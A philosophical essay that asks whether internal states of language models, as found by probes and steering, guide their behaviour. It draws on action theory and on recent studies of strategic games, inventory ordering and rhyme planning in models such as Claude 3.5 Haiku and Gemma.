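Stated judgements can also be worse than behaviour. Li, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *From Knowing to Acting*, compared the tools that 18 models named as necessary with the tools they used, without examining internal states. On 398 tasks that needed no tools, GPT-5 correctly named no tools as necessary for 94% of the tasks but used no tools on only 59%. One version of Qwen3-235B named no tools as necessary for 8% of the tasks but used no tools on 45%.

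### Beliefs about an opponent

A player can make a bad move because she misjudges her opponent, or because she chooses badly despite judging him correctly. Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, tested the judgement and the choice separately in Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B. In their simplest game, both players choose A or B in each round, and the prompt lists the payoffs. The opponent chooses A with a fixed probability, which the model has to infer from earlier rounds.

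They define a "belief" as the most accurate estimate a linear probe can read from the model when it is about to choose, whether or not the model uses that estimate. The idle unit h3 would count as a belief under this definition, but not under Herrmann and Levinstein's.

The models often made mistakes in turning observations into beliefs. The probes were usually more accurate than the estimates the models gave when asked. But when the models needed an extra step of inference to work out which of two types of opponent they faced, the probes' accuracy fell from over 75% in the larger models to below 65%. The decoded beliefs also responded less to new evidence as a long game went on.

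To test how well the model acts on its beliefs, Sobotka and colleagues calculated what a player would earn by always choosing the best move given the decoded belief. This player did better than the model in about 95% of games. Llama 3.1 70B scored only 34% of the way from random to perfect play, roughly what a player would score by picking the better move two times in three.

Only part of this shortfall comes from neglecting a belief. The payoffs were random, so in about half the games one move was better whatever the opponent did. A model that chose the other move had failed to compare the payoffs, and no belief about the opponent would have helped. The probe may also have worked out part of the estimate itself, since a simple predictor could estimate the opponent's strategy nearly as well from past moves as the probe could from the model's states. This was not true of the other quantities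 tested, such as the opponent's type. But the models also earned less than they would have by acting on their own stated estimates, and that comparison does not involve a probe.

Steering provides some evidence that the decoded belief affects the choice. In around 70% of trials, pushing a model's state towards a different belief about the opponent moved its choices closer to those it made against such an opponent. Chance would give 50%, and the rate for gpt-oss 20B in a version of poker was about that.

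The models also had a bias toward the label A, which competed with the belief in determining their choices. They often gave the better move a probability above 90% when it was called A, but much less when it was called B. The bias persisted when the researchers listed B first, so it followed the letter rather than its position in the list. Writing the decoded belief into the prompt reduced the bias but did not reliably improve the payoffs. In GPT-5.4 mini, a newer model whose internal states the researchers could not examine, the mismatch between stated beliefs and play mostly disappeared in games with two moves but returned in games with three.

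### The cost of not acting

To calculate how much an agent loses by failing to act on what it knows, we have to know how well it could have done with that information. Suppose a port is closed with probability 0.7. Flying goods in costs $100, and if the port is closed and no goods are flown in, the shortage costs $200. An agent that never flies goods in loses $140 on average. An agent that can see whether the port is closed flies them in only when it is, and pays $70 on average. An agent that knows only the probability does best to fly them in every time, for $100. So if the first agent also knew only the probability, $40 of the $70 gap between it and the agent that can see the port comes from failing to act on what it knew, and the other $30 comes from not knowing whether the port was closed.

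Deb and Krishnan (2026), in *STOCKTAKE*, built a test around this idea. A language model orders stock for an importer for 26 weeks while hidden conditions, such as congestion at a port or a surge in demand, come and go whatever it orders. The reference policy receives the same weekly reports as the model, calculates the probability of each hidden condition, and picks the order that is cheapest over about 200 simulated futures. A much simpler policy ignores all signs of trouble and tops up the stock to a fixed level. The model's score is

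skill = (C<sub>simple</sub> − C<sub>model</sub>) / (C<sub>simple</sub> − C<sub>reference</sub>),

where C is the total cost. In one episode the simple policy spent $9,101, the reference $6,932 and Claude Sonnet 5 $8,539, so Claude's skill was 562/2,169, or 0.26.

The four models had to explain each order in writing, and their explanations mentioned between 84% and 88% of the hidden problems, usually within a week. Yet their average skill ranged from 0.62 for GPT-5.4 to −0.23 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which would have done better if it had ignored the signs. DeepSeek-V4-Pro noticed when a canal closed, but it bought so much extra stock and freight cover that the costs continued long after the canal reopened two weeks later.

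Simply counting how often shelves were empty would have been misleading. All four models ran out of stock more often in weeks when they correctly named a problem than in weeks when they missed one, probably because severe problems are easier to notice. DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Grok 4.5, the two models with negative skill, were among those that ran out least often in the weeks they diagnosed correctly, because they overspent on protection.

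Deb and Krishnan conclude that the models fail mainly because they don't act on what they know. But their reference policy uses the true probability that each problem will start or end, while the models get only a description in words. Naming a problem also doesn't show that a model can work out what to do about it. In the episode above, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote that the port was congested but ordered nothing, because it counted 104 units stuck behind the congestion as stock that would soon arrive. This looks more like a mistake about the consequences of congestion than a failure to act on a belief about them.

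### Four readings of the gap

When a probe reads the right answer from a network that gives a wrong one, there are at least four possible explanations:

- **By-product:** the network has computed the answer, but no later step uses it.
- **Outweighed or blocked:** the state favours the right answer, but something else has a stronger effect or cuts off its influence.
- **Context-dependent:** the network uses the state for some tasks or prompts but not for this one.
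- **Probe's own work:** the state contains only the ingredients of the answer, and the probe combines them.

When one internal state outweighs another, the weaker one can look like a by-product that has no effect on the output. Suppose a network's output is the sign of s + 2r, where s represents the right answer and r represents a habit, such as a preference for the letter A. If s is −1 and r is +1, the sum is 1 and the network wrongly outputs +1. Changing s to +1 raises the sum to 3, but the output stays the same. A researcher who looked only at the output would conclude that the network ignores s. If the researcher first set r to 0, changing s would change the output.

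| Readings to separate | Experiment | If the first is right | If the second is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| By-product or outweighed | Remove the competing influence and swap the state | Output does not change | Output follows the state |
| By-product or context-dependent | Swap the state on many other tasks and prompts | No effect on any of them | An effect on some |
| Outweighed or context-dependent | On the failed prompts only, remove the competing influence and swap the state | Output follows the state | Output does not change |
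| Probe's own work or by-product | Train an equally simple probe on the input itself | It does about as well | It does much worse |
| Probe's own work or outweighed | Remove the competing influence and leave the state alone | Answers stay wrong | Answers become right |
| Probe's own work or context-dependent | Train the probe where the state is known to drive the output, then test it on the failed prompts | Accuracy collapses | Accuracy stays high |

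Three of these experiments require the researcher to identify the competing influence correctly. If she removes the wrong one, an internal state that influences the output but is outweighed will still look like a by-product.

The game experiments fit the second reading best, because steering had some effect and the preference for the letter A competed with it. Sobotka and colleagues add that the decoded belief may be only one part of a richer state that controls the choice. They count this case, too, as a failure to turn belief into action, because the model had accurate information and did not fully use it. That is reasonable for judging how well a model plays, but it does not show whether the decoded state influences the choice.

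The next step for tool use would be to swap the internal state that represents whether a tool is needed, while leaving the question unchanged. For triage, the next step would be to train a probe on the words of the messages alone. If that probe's AUROC were close to 0.98, there would be little reason to think that Qwen had identified which patients were in danger.

### Knowing better

People also fail to do what they know they should. In Plato's *Protagoras*, Socrates argues that this can't happen, because anyone who takes the worse course must be ignorant of what is better. Aristotle thought weak-willed people have knowledge only in the way someone asleep or drunk has it, and compared them to drunks reciting the verses of Empedocles. Donald Davidson and many later philosophers have accepted that people can act against their own better judgement.

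A smoker who knows that cigarettes are harmful still knows it when she lights one. She warns her children not to start, buys nicotine patches and regrets the cigarette afterwards. One failure to act on the knowledge is therefore weak evidence that she lacks it, because it can explain so much else that she does. If it made no difference to anything she said, did or felt, we would have little reason to think she had it.

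The psychologist Philip Zelazo and colleagues found a similar pattern in young children in the 1990s. Three-year-olds who had been sorting cards by colour often kept doing so after an experimenter told them to sort by shape. Yet they could answer correctly when asked where each shape should go, so the new rule guided their answers but not their sorting.

A state in a network could likewise fail to control one output and still count as knowledge if it controlled others. Herrmann and Levinstein require that a model use its beliefs, but a state can meet this requirement to a degree, so it allows for such failures. The triage study tested only one kind of answer. Researchers could learn more by asking Qwen which of two patients a nurse should see first, then checking whether changing the state for hazards changes that answer. If it does, there is a stronger case that Qwen knows which patients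 are in danger, even though it sometimes fails to recommend urgent care.

Failure counts more directly against know-how. By Hawley's test, a nurse who would miss half the emergencies even if she tried does not know how to do triage, however much she knows about each patient. The smoker, by contrast, may know how to refuse a cigarette but not try to. Qwen was trying, in Harding and Sharadin's sense, because its replies were directed at the task.

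For this reason, weakness of will is a poor model for the triage failures. A closer comparison is a junior doctor who feels uneasy about a patient but sends him home because she cannot say what is wrong. Her unease may be a reliable sign of danger, and a colleague who noticed it could use it to decide which patients to examine again. But if she does not treat her unease as a reason to think the patient is ill, it is doubtful that she knows he is ill.

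## What guidance requires beyond causing the output

Suppose the junior doctor's unease makes her hands shake, and she knocks the emergency button while reaching for a pen. A team arrives and treats the patient in time. Her unease was a response to his condition and led to the right treatment, but it didn't guide her, because she hit the button by accident and this happened to suit the situation.

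A state can fit the situation and cause the right behaviour without guiding it. Philosophers of action call this a deviant causal chain. Guidance must therefore require something more, and most proposals about what that is can be turned into an experiment on a network.

### The climber and the wild pigs

Donald Davidson held that people act intentionally only if a suitable desire and belief cause what they do. For example, a woman might flip a switch because she wants to light the room and believes that flipping the switch will light it. But Davidson saw that being caused by a suitable desire and belief is not enough to make an action intentional. In his example from 1973, a climber holding another man on a rope wants to be rid of the weight and the danger, and knows that loosening his grip would achieve this. The thought unnerves him so much that his grip loosens. His desire and belief gave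 him a reason to loosen his grip and also caused it to loosen, yet he did not let go intentionally.

Events can also depart from the plan after the movement. A man shoots at his enemy and misses, but the shot wakes a herd of wild pigs, which trample the enemy to death.

Alfred Mele and Paul Moser tried to exclude such cases by requiring that the action follow the person's plan, and the man's plan did not include any pigs. In *Action, Deviance, and Guidance*, Di Nucci (2013) replies that we can always invent a new accident to fit a more detailed plan. If the plan is to hit the victim in the chest, we can imagine that the bullet strikes her bulletproof vest and knocks her onto a knife. In another of his examples, Ian shoots at Jen and she dies. The bullet follows exactly the path he intended, but only because an invisible superhero steered it from halfway. Di Nucci denies that Ian killed Jen,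 because Ian did not control the bullet.

The superhero case is a persuasive objection to the view that matching a plan is enough. It suggests that we should look at how an intention leads to a result, not only at whether the two match. The case doesn't make causes irrelevant, and Di Nucci accepts that a person's control may itself consist of causal mechanisms.

In 2007, Markus Schlosser argued that the climber's desire and belief do not cause the movement in virtue of their content. They loosen his grip only by making him nervous, and nervousness isn't about anything. So what he wanted does not explain why his hands loosened rather than tightened. Torbjörn Tännsjö objected that many parts of ordinary actions are like this. When someone kicks a ball, her leg makes many small movements that don't respond to the content of her wish to kick it. A defender of Schlosser can answer that the kick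 is intentional but the small movements are not.

To apply Schlosser's idea to a network, suppose a language model has a state that represents danger to a patient. When this state is very active, it overwhelms the later layers, and the model produces its most common phrase, which happens to be "call your doctor". The state represents danger and causes suitable advice, but only in the way the climber's wish caused him to let go. A researcher could test for this by replacing the state with an equally large one that represents something harmless. If the advice stays the same, the content of the original state made no difference to it. The accidental direction in GPT-2 was a related case, because swapping it produced the predicted answer by a route that was inactive on ordinary inputs.

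Kearl (2023), in *What we know when we act*, proposes that desires and beliefs cause an action in the right way when the person's behaviour manifests the knowledge that makes up her ability. In one example, Al, who has never played darts, copies what he thinks is the right arm movement, hits the bullseye with his first throw, then misses with all the others. In another, Billy, a good cyclist, starts a right turn by steering briefly to the left, as cyclists do, although he would say he steers right. Kearl holds that Al did not hit the bullseye intentionally but that Billy turned intentionally, because Billy's knowledge guided him even though he couldn't state it.

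That seems the right verdict on both cases. But the proposal is hard to apply to an unfamiliar system unless we can already tell when the system is using its knowledge. The climber knows how to let go of a rope, and we deny that he manifested this knowledge because we already regard what happened as an accident.

### The coasting driver

In *The Problem of Action* (1978), Harry Frankfurt held that a movement is an action if the person guides it while it is happening, whatever caused it beforehand. In his example, a driver lets his car coast downhill and never touches the controls because he is satisfied with its speed and direction. He still guides the car, because he is ready and able to intervene if necessary.

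Frankfurt says that behaviour is purposive when adjustments would compensate for anything that interfered with its course, and whatever caused the interference does not also explain the adjustments. The second condition rules out lucky corrections. For example, nothing guides a car if a gust of wind pushes it to the left and then swirls round and pushes it back.

Some purposive behaviour is not action. When the light fades, a person's pupils widen, and a mechanism in her body controls how much. The widening serves a purpose, but it is not something she does. Frankfurt says that in such cases a mechanism, rather than the person, guides the movement.

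A simple example shows how guidance in Frankfurt's sense differs from causing an outcome through a representation. Two carts each have five steps in which to travel from 0 to 10 along a track, and each stores the target, 10, in an internal state. The fixed cart divides the distance by five at the start and then moves 2 units at every step. The adjusting cart recalculates before each step, dividing the distance left by the number of steps left. If nobody interferes, both carts stop at 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10. If we change the stored target to 20 before they start, both end at 20, so this intervention cannot tell them apart. But suppose someone pushes each cart back by 4 units after its third step:

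| Cart | After step 3 | After the push | After step 4 | After step 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 6 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Adjusting | 6 | 2 | 6 | 10 |

Only the adjusting cart corrects its course. By Frankfurt's standard, its movement is purposive even when nobody pushes it off course, just as the driver guides his car without touching the wheel.

However, correction alone seems insufficient for guidance. A marble at the bottom of a bowl rolls back after a push, but nothing guides it there. The adjusting cart differs from the marble because its correction depends on what its internal state represents. If we change the target to 20 just after the push, the cart moves 9 units in each of the last two steps and reaches 20. Nothing in the bowl represents the bottom in this way. A state seems to guide behaviour in the fullest sense when it represents an outcome and sets the standard for corrections.

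We also have to decide which disturbances a system should be able to correct. The four-unit network with a backup could correct for setting h1 to zero but not for reversing it. Self-repair in language models raises the same problem. A later layer that makes up for a missing one may be helping to restore the right answer, or it may respond to the gap in a fixed way that would sometimes make the answer worse. To find out, researchers would have to disturb the model in several ways and check whether the later layers correct each one.

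Di Nucci also finds a conflict within Frankfurt's work. In 1969, Frankfurt argued that people can be responsible for what they do even if they could not have done otherwise. His example was a man who acts for his own reasons while someone stands by, ready to force him if he shows any sign of changing his mind. Di Nucci argues that this example fails if action requires guidance as Frankfurt later described it. If the coasting driver had a passenger with a second set of controls, who would override any attempt to change course, the driver would not be in a position to intervene. Yet as long as the passenger did nothing, the driver would still seem to guide the car.

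One reply is that guidance resembles fragility. A glass packed in foam is still fragile, although the foam would stop it from breaking if we dropped it. Likewise, the driver may keep his ability to correct the car's course even though the passenger would prevent him from using it. So before concluding that a network cannot make corrections, a researcher may have to switch off a safety filter that blocks them.

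### Knowing when one is doing badly

The adjusting cart detects how far it is from the target, but not whether its way of getting there is good. In *Concepts and Action* (2019), David Löwenstein argues that people who know how to do something can also judge this. On his account, they reliably perform an activity well because they understand its standards and this understanding guides them. The understanding is a capacity to assess performances, both their own and other people's. Löwenstein calls this guidance "responsible control" because the person aims to meet the standards and does not just happen to meet them.

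He follows Ryle, who compared skilled people to referees. Referees are ready to blow their whistles even when they aren't blowing them. Someone who has memorised the multiplication tables may always answer correctly, yet her understanding of multiplication doesn't guide her answers. Ryle thought the same of clocks and circus seals, which perform reliably but without understanding.

Critics of such views object that skilled people often have no time to judge what they are doing. Löwenstein replies that these judgements can be automatic. Even when people would rather not read a billboard, they read it correctly by using their knowledge of how to read. Similarly, a skilled person may notice only afterwards that she has judged her own performance and acted on the judgement. He adds that an automatic routine can count as guided by understanding if someone deliberately developed it to meet the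 standards of the activity.

This makes the view more plausible for people but harder to apply to networks. Engineers deliberately train a network until its outputs meet a standard, so the outputs may count as guided by the engineers' understanding. To show that the network's own assessment guides it, a researcher would need to find a state that registers the quality of its work and change it. For example, if the researcher makes the state mark a correct line of a calculation as wrong, the network should go back and revise that line.

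Natalia Waights Hickman brings in the situation differently. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists her among intellectualists who appeal to a practical or "executive" way of knowing facts. On this approach, the beginner at the pool and the swimmer may know the same fact about how to swim, but the swimmer's knowledge disposes her to attend to her situation and adjust what she does. If waves come from her right, for instance, she turns her head to the left to breathe.

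Anti-intellectualists may ask what the fact contributes once the swimmer has these dispositions, since they could equally belong to an ability. An experiment on a network might help. A state that represents a destination should lead to a left turn at one junction and a right turn at another. If changing the represented destination changes all the turns to suit, one piece of information explains many adjustments, and it is more natural to treat it as knowledge of a fact. If the network has a separate habit for each junction, and each has to be changed separately, the fact explains nothing. The unit h1 in the four-unit network is too simple for this test, because a given value of h1 always leads to the same output.

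### A program made of executable steps

Someone may know every step of a recipe and still be unable to follow it because she can't separate an egg. On Pavese's account, a system represents a task practically when it breaks the task down into instructions for operations it can perform, as a computer program does.

Pavese illustrates this with electronic keyboards in *Practical Representation*. Each ordinary key is an elementary command to play one note. Some keyboards also have a button that plays two, three or four notes at once, which she calls a chunked command. One keyboard may therefore need four commands to play a tune that another plays with one. The commands stand for the same notes but in different practical ways, which depend on what each keyboard can do. Psychologists have found that practice similarly turns a series of movements into a single unit in people.

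The same instruction can therefore be practical for one system and useless to another. To multiply 23 by 4, a machine that can only add could start from 0 and add 23 four times. A machine that can double numbers could double 23 to get 46, then double 46 to get 92. Only the doubling machine can directly follow the instruction "double it twice".

This partly answers Koethe's worry that a practical way of thinking just means the way people who already have the know-how think, because we can check whether a machine can double numbers before we ask whether it can multiply by 4. But the account also ties know-how closely to ability. The Stanford Encyclopedia notes that representing a task in this way entails being able to perform it. The pianist who lost her arms would therefore lose her practical representation of playing, unless we count her arms among the circumstances.

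Joshua Habgood-Coote argues that intellectualism faces a version of a familiar problem, that whether a method is reliable depends on how broadly we describe it, as with Susie's method of annoying Joe. Neil Levy points out that the representations behind skilled movement do not use concepts, so an account limited to practical ways of thinking would leave them out. Pavese now allows for practical representations that use concepts and ones that do not.

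Followers of Ramsey might also say that we don't need to talk about representation, since we can explain what a keyboard does by describing its circuits. Pavese concedes this for keyboards but not for the commands that control human movement. Those commands adjust to the surroundings and change as the task unfolds, whereas a keyboard's keys do nothing until someone presses them. This difference suggests how to answer the same objection for a network. A researcher who claims to have found a program inside a network should be able to replace one step with another that the network can carry out, and predict how the rest of the behaviour will change.

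Practical representation also helps with a kind of skill that is a problem for Frankfurt's condition. In 1951, the psychologist Karl Lashley noted that pianists play fast passages too quickly to use feedback from one movement to shape the next. They must prepare the whole sequence in advance. During a fast run, a pianist resembles the fixed cart, and she can correct her playing only afterwards. We would still say that she guides her playing, so Frankfurt's condition may apply to the performance as a whole and not to each movement.

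### Guidance without belief

People tend to grasp a book lower on its spine when they are going to put it on a higher shelf. The lower grip is awkward at first but makes the book easier to place. Few people have any belief about where on the spine to hold a book, yet their initial grip suits how the movement will end.

*Motor Representation and Knowledge of Skilled Action* (Sinigaglia and Butterfill, 2020) appeals to motor representations to explain such adjustments. These represent the outcome of an action, such as moving a book from one place to another, and not just joint movements. Some represent grasping an object in the same way whether a hand, a mouth or a tool does the grasping. The body can reach most outcomes through very many combinations of movements, and representing the outcome makes the movements easier to control.

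Sinigaglia and Butterfill review evidence that the same representations help people understand what others are doing. In one study, experimenters taught blindfolded people an unusual way of walking. Afterwards, the participants were better at recognising the walk by sight, and those who could do it better also recognised it better. In other studies, briefly disrupting people's ability to represent actions in this way made them slower or less accurate at judging what someone else was trying to do. A representation that helps with both performing and recognising an action does more than trigger a movement, so Ramsey's comparison with a firing pin fits it poorly.

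Some philosophers deny that a single kind of representation can both control an action and track somebody else's. A representation that controls an action is meant to make the world match it, whereas one that tracks an action is meant to match the world. Sinigaglia and Butterfill begin their reply with the example of an oven whose light stays on until the oven reaches the temperature on the dial. A cook could turn the dial to set the temperature, or turn it until the light goes out to find out how hot the oven already is. The same dial can therefore serve both purposes, depending on how the cook uses it.

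The account has a more serious gap, which Sinigaglia and Butterfill call the interface problem. Motor representations influence what people know about the actions they observe, but nobody has established how. Language models that fail to call a calculator pose a similar problem. A researcher may find one state that represents the need for the tool and another that controls the call, and still not know how information gets from one to the other.

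Sinigaglia and Butterfill warn against extending results about small bodily movements to a skill such as winning elections. The same caution applies to writing an essay or a computer program. But their work shows that a state can guide behaviour without being a belief, so a network's internal state could still guide its behaviour even if that state fails Herrmann and Levinstein's standards for belief.

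### Testing the conditions on a network

Each of these proposals suggests a different experiment:

| Condition | Experiment | Evidence that the condition holds |
|---|---|---|
| Causing through content (Schlosser) | Replace the state with an equally large one that represents something else | The output changes to suit the new content |
| Correction (Frankfurt) | Disturb the process midway in several different ways | Later steps bring the behaviour back on course |
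| Responsible control (Löwenstein) | Change the state that registers whether a step was good | The network revises a step that the state marks as bad |
| Adjusting to the situation (Waights Hickman) | Keep the state and change the situation | The same state leads to a different, suitable output |
| Practical representation (Pavese) | Replace one step of the program with another the network can carry out | The new step appears in the behaviour and the rest adapts |
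| Motor representation (Sinigaglia and Butterfill) | Change the final goal, then separately change the means of reaching it | Early steps suit the new goal, and the state stays the same when only the means change |

A system can pass one of these tests and fail another. The adjusting cart corrects its course but has no state that registers how well it is travelling. The fixed cart fails the correction test but passes Schlosser's, because changing its target changes where it goes.

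A researcher's choice of experiment also depends on how the network works. A network that classifies an image in a single pass has no earlier output to correct, although its later layers may correct its earlier ones. A language model generates text one token at a time, using its earlier tokens as input, so a researcher can insert a mistake into the text and see whether the model recovers. But recovery doesn't show which internal state guided the correction. To find that out, she would also have to change the state that represents the goal and check whether the model's corrections lead to the new goal.

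Of the experiments described so far, those on Othello-GPT come closest to testing adjustment. Whether a disc on one square makes a move legal depends on the rest of the board, so the same value for that square should have different effects in different positions. The edited networks generally predicted suitable moves across many positions. The experiments did not test correction, because Li and colleagues wanted the network to follow the altered board and would have counted the edit as a failure if it had restored the original.

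### Whether guidance needs an agent

Frankfurt's example of the pupils suggests an objection to all these tests. If a mechanism can guide the widening of a person's pupils without her guiding it, then a mechanism can correct a network's output without the network guiding anything. On this view, only an agent can guide its behaviour, so the tests are relevant only if the network is an agent.

Being an agent may not require intentions or reasons like ours. Frankfurt contrasted a spider walking with one whose legs a boy moves by pulling strings tied to them. The walking spider guides its legs, and Frankfurt thought it could do so without such intentions or reasons. *Mind and Reality Lecture 12*, a set of lecture notes by Butterfill, asks whether we are sure that spiders have no intentions. If they do, the example no longer counts against Davidson. Either way, Frankfurt needs to explain why the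 spider guides its legs but a person does not guide the dilation of her pupils.

Denis Buehler's *Guidance of Visual Attention* tries to use empirical research in psychology to say what it is for an individual, and not just a part of one, to guide something. Buehler identifies a primate's guidance of its visual attention with central executive control, the system that coordinates the animal's mental tasks. The pupil reflex works without this system, which would explain why we don't attribute the reflex to the person. A researcher could look for a similar system in a language model, but the model might have no single part that coordinates the rest.

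Simon Goldstein and Benjamin Levinstein argue in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* that language models have robust internal representations, partly because changing those representations changes the output in the expected way. But they approach agency through beliefs and desires, which they hold also require stable dispositions to act. They leave open whether language models have such dispositions.

Coding agents, language models with tools such as code editors, break a goal into smaller ones, test their work and try again when something fails. Some write a list of steps and then follow it. This looks like guidance, and it includes the correction that Frankfurt required. But users set the agents' goals, and many agents start each session with no memory of earlier ones. Small changes in a prompt can also make a model behave very differently. Goldstein and Levinstein consider this potentially the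 most serious threat to the view that models have beliefs and desires.

Goldstein and Levinstein consider the response that each conversation creates a separate agent, so a model might want to win at chess in one conversation and to write a good poem in another. This would remove the need for stability between conversations, but an agent that lasts for one conversation should still pursue its goal steadily within it. Another response is that a model has one underlying goal, such as pleasing the user, which produces different behaviour in different conversations. But almost anything a model does could count as an attempt to please, so this goal explains the behaviour only if we can also use it to predict what the model would refuse to do or go back and correct. To make progress, they suggest varying the prompts in strategic games and checking whether a model sticks to a coherent plan.

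Philosophers disagree about what a system needs in order to have beliefs and desires. According to interpretationism, which Daniel Dennett and Donald Davidson defended, a system has them if attributing them to it best explains its behaviour, whatever is going on inside it. According to representationalism, which Jerry Fodor and Fred Dretske defended, the system must have internal states that represent the world and play the right part in producing its behaviour.

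Interpretationism is an alternative to searching for a guiding state. An interpretationist who watched the adjusting cart return to its course in many conditions could say that it wanted to reach 10, without opening it to look for a stored target. A probe or an intervention might help her predict the cart's behaviour, but it would not give her grounds to reject a good explanation of what the cart does. A representationalist could reject that explanation because of what she found inside the cart. If two systems behaved alike and only one contained a state that represented its goal, she might deny that the other had a goal at all.

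Guidance by a mechanism is still guidance, and this is the most direct reply to the objection about agents. Frankfurt himself describes purposive behaviour as guided by a mechanism, and adds that when a person acts, this guidance is her own. The mechanism that controls a person's pupils responds to changes in the light whether or not we call her the agent of that response. Similarly, researchers can find out whether a state directs a network's corrections without first deciding whether the network is an agent.

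This reply seems right about the state, but it does not establish that the network acts. *The Guidance Theory of Action*, a critical review from 2021, criticises existing theories that use Frankfurt's idea to distinguish actions from mere movements without appealing to psychological causes. It recommends starting instead from his claim that actions and mere movements are inherently different, and turns to Elizabeth Anscombe's work for an account that takes this difference seriously. If that is correct, we should not expect to turn a movement into an action by adding a mechanism that corrects it.

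Guidance by a mechanism is enough for an operator who wants to know whether a network will keep giving the right output when something disturbs it. She needs to know which disturbances the mechanism corrects and what outcome it corrects towards, and neither depends on whether the network is an agent.

Whether there is an agent matters more when we say that the network itself knew what to do, or that it failed to act on its own judgement. Löwenstein (2017), in *Know-how as Competence*, accepts loose talk of machines knowing how to do things, but leaves open whether they really do. On his account, a network with a mechanism that reliably corrected its errors would have only an ability, not know-how, unless its own understanding of the task guided what it did.

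## Networks that appear to plan

A network that plans has an internal state that represents a future outcome and shapes the steps leading up to it. Such a state is a promising candidate for a representation that guides behaviour. Researchers have looked for such states in language models that write rhymes and in networks that play games.

In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) say that a model plans for a word only if its representation of the word causes it both to produce the word later (forward planning) and to write a context in which the word fits (backward planning). A probe that can read a later output from an earlier state is not enough to show planning. Their example is a model that always outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could probably predict many of its outputs in advance, but the task needs no planning.

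A model that continues "The capital of Texas" with "is Austin" may already represent Austin when it reads "Texas". If that representation later produces "Austin", the model has planned forward. It has planned backward only if the representation also helped to produce "is". That is unlikely, because the model would write "is" whatever the capital was.

### A rabbit at the end of the line

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku writes rhyming couplets. Given the first line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". It might have chosen "rabbit" only when it reached the end of the line and needed a word that rhymed and made sense, or it might have chosen it before starting the line.

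Lindsey and colleagues used a cross-layer transcoder, a second network that learns to reproduce the model's computations using units, most of which are inactive on any given input. Many of these units, called features, correspond to recognisable concepts. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the newline token that ends the first line, before the model had written any of the second line.

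The researchers then suppressed both features and activated one for "green", which they had found in another poem. They tried this at each token in turn, and the last word changed only when they intervened at the newline. The "rabbit" features also promoted features for comparisons such as "like a". When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model dropped the comparison and wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit".

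In a random sample of 25 poems, researchers activated the feature for "rabbit" or "green" at the newline, and the model ended its line with that word in 70% of cases. After a first line about a bot named Claude, for instance, it wrote "who tried to be helpful and green". One line they list as a success for "rabbit" ends in "hare", so the feature may represent the animal and not just the word.

These results meet Schlosser's condition that a state cause behaviour through its content, because putting a new word in the plan produced a line that suited it. They also fit Waights Hickman's idea of adjusting to the situation, since the same feature led to a different line in each poem. They do not show correction, which a researcher could test by forcing an unsuitable word into the middle of the line and seeing whether the model still reached "rabbit".

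The interventions probably took the model outside its natural range. Lindsey and colleagues suppressed features by setting them to negative values, which the features never have naturally, and they do not report the strength they used on the poems. In another experiment in the same study, they had to raise some features to six times their normal activity to change the model's answer. We therefore know less about how much the "rabbit" feature does at its ordinary strength. Still, an unnaturally strong intervention would be more likely to produce nonsense than a coherent line ending in the new word.

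It is also unclear how often Haiku plans. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. They suggest that the transcoder may have missed some of these features, or that Haiku does not always plan.

### Rhyming with and without a plan

Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan*, looked for the same ability in 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They steered each model at a single token, using 1.5 times the difference between its average states for lines with two different rhymes. In most models, this produced the new rhyme about as often as the model normally rhymed. When they steered Gemma2 9B from "-ing" towards "-ight", a line that had ended "where true joy will sing" became "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". They conclude that planning is universal in models with at least a billion parameters.

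However, steering worked most consistently at the last word of the first line. A state there may record only which word the next line has to rhyme with. Changing it would then be like changing the first line, and even a model that did not plan ahead would produce the new rhyme.

Maar and colleagues also tested whether a line leads up to its rhyme. They removed the first line of each couplet and the last word of the second, and asked each model to supply the missing word. All the models chose a word with the right rhyme more often than expected by chance. Backward planning could explain this, but there are other explanations. A first line about the night makes a second line about light more likely, whether or not the model plans the rhyme. A model might also keep writing until a rhyming word happens to fit and then end the line, in which case the words before the rhyme would tend to suggest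 it.

Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan*, tested the first line's last word and the newline separately. They used interchange interventions between first lines with different endings, such as "fright" and "fear", so every replacement was a state that the model had produced itself. The table shows how often the model's second line rhymed with the other first line when they replaced the state at every layer, based on 100 completions from five pairs of first lines.

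| Model | State replaced at the last word | State replaced at the newline |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |

Probes could read the coming rhyme from the newline in the largest model of each family, but only Gemma-3-27B used that information. In that model, replacing the last word's state stopped changing the rhyme at around layer 30 of 62, just as replacing the newline's state began to change it. This suggests that the later layers get the rhyme from the newline even without intervention.

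Ma and Rui traced most of the transfer to five attention heads. Swapping only what these heads had copied from the last word to the newline produced the new rhyme in 57% of completions. Swapping the newline's whole state at the best single layer produced it in 63%, and swapping random heads never produced it.

Gemma-3-27B may still have stored only a rhyme sound at the newline, rather than a particular word. Ma and Rui checked whether the last word had the new rhyme, but not whether the earlier words led up to it. They would have got the same result if the model had only copied the rhyme sound from one token to the next.

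Hanna and Ameisen tested whether Qwen-3 models with up to 14 billion parameters prepare for a rhyme. They changed the features for the rhyming sound at the end of the first line, multiplying the old ones by −3 and those for a new rhyme by 7. The largest models then produced the new rhyme about 40% of the time. They then removed the last word from the line written with this steering and from the line written without it. When they steered the model towards the new rhyme again, it found a rhyming word equally often for both lines, so it had done little to prepare for the new rhyme when writing the steered line.

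Hanna and Ameisen also found how these models rhyme. Partway through the second line, features that signal that the line is nearing its end become active. They direct attention back to the end of the first line, which makes the rhyming sound available when the model produces the last word.

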